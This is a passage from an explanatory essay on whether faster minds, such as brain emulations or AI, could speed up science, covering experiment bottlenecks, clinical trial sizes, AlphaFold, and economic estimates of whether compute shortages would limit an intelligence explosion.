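Yudkowsky accepts a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, a yes-or-no answer can rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Picking out one theory from a million equally likely ones therefore takes about 20 yes-or-no experiments, however clever the researchers are. If they choose experiments that each rule out only a tenth of the remaining theories, they need about 130. If each experiment takes a month, choosing well saves more than nine years.

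More careful planning at the start might have avoided decades of uncertainty about whether monkeys live longer if they eat less. In the late 1980s, researchers at the National Institute on Aging and the University of Wisconsin began separate experiments in which some monkeys ate about 30 percent less. In 2009, the Wisconsin team reported fewer deaths from age-related causes among the monkeys on the restricted diet. Three years later, the National Institute on Aging team reported no improvement in survival. The teams had given their monkeys different food and started the diets at different ages, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

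Better thinking could also shorten clinical trials by finding better drugs. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to detect any benefit. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while one with an effect of 1 needs only 16. Recruiting 16 patients is much faster, but the researchers must still treat them for as long as the drug takes to act.

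### Replacing the experiment with a model

If researchers could simulate a cell accurately, they could run the simulation as fast as their computers allowed. Kelly replies that the researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual speed.

AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports both sides. It produces many answers in minutes that used to take months or years in a laboratory, and Amodei cites it as proof that a new method can overtake decades of careful physical modelling. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over roughly 50 years. Similarly, the United States has relied largely on simulations to maintain its nuclear weapons since 1992, but it had already carried out more than 1,000 real tests by then.

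Biologists are much further from simulating a whole cell. According to McCarty, they can't reliably predict whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, so they have to try it. *E. coli* has about 4,400 genes that code for proteins, and nobody knows what hundreds of them do. Animals are even harder to predict. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40 percent died soon after birth, while the rest appeared normal.

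Brain science would be the main exception, because a working emulation is already an accurate simulation of a brain. If emulations ran 1,000 times faster than human brains and agreed to take part, psychologists could study the effects of 50 years' practice in 18 days. But they couldn't learn why memory fails in old people from a model that leaves out how cells age.

### Computing power as a laboratory

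AI research would face the same bottleneck, even though its experiments run on computers. Training a large model can take months, and at a speed-up of 1,000, one month is 82 subjective years. Emulations would also run on computers, so hardware used for experiments could not run more researchers.

Since 2025, economists have been trying to work out whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from rapidly improving itself. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is zero, thinking and experiments are needed in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels, so a surplus of either is useless.

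*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the firms bought much more of it per employee. A simple model of these choices gives an elasticity of 2.58, so thinking could largely replace computing power.

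Their other model uses the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest AI systems. Those systems grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, extra researchers would soon run out of experiments. Runaway progress would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that progress kept accelerating even with a fixed amount of research effort, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

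Neither estimate is reliable. They come from 27 observations, and the data on research computing is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every firm had always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

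It is also unclear how often researchers need large experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carried over reliably, a firm could run 1,000 experiments for the price of one. Better researchers might manage with smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu's model doesn't allow for this, so even its pessimistic version may underestimate what greater intelligence could do.

The debate was still open in September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, noted that progress in AI algorithms has historically depended on growth in computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital may slow that growth.

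*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for a related limit. If machines can do a share α of research tasks, and L people do the rest, then even unlimited computing power can't raise research capacity above

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and lies between 0 and 1. When σ is close to 0, this is Amdahl's law again, and automating 90 percent of the tasks makes research at most ten times as productive. When σ is 0.5, the limit rises to 100 times.

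Emulations could do all the mental tasks that only people can do in this model. The remaining tasks would need laboratories and machines, which would not become more plentiful just because emulations did the thinking. But the formula's result depends heavily on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

### Which limits would give way?

Amodei points out that limits that are firm at first may loosen later, because researchers can use their intelligence to build better tools. A physicist can't produce missing data just by thinking, but she may find a cheaper way to build the accelerator that would provide it.

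Greater intelligence should help most with choosing experiments, drawing conclusions from little data, and inventing instruments or drugs that make later tests easier. Being limited to human intelligence could hold science back in these parts of the bottleneck. Unaltered emulations could partly compensate by spending a subjective year planning each experiment, which would take less than nine hours of real time at a speed-up of 1,000. The extra planning won't help if the best plan depends on an idea they can't have.

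More money or more people would ease other limits, even if no one were smarter. A field can buy more laboratories, telescopes and computers, and run more independent projects at once. For example, a trial needs about 30,000 patients, however smart its researchers are, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. If emulations made the economy grow as quickly as Hanson expects, equipment might become cheap, though recruiting volunteers might still be expensive.

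Laws and customs fit neither group well. A brilliant lawyer might design a faster system for approving drugs, and a rich company might pay for more inspectors, but people would still have to accept the change.

Researchers would still have to wait for the light from a distant supernova to arrive, and no signal they sent could travel faster than light. Some biological waits may be just as fixed. Suppose a drug causes dementia 30 years after treatment, with no detectable sign before then. If researchers can't find the danger in existing data or by simulation, they will have to wait 30 years to discover it. Regulators could approve the drug after two years, but they would be accepting a risk of unknown size.
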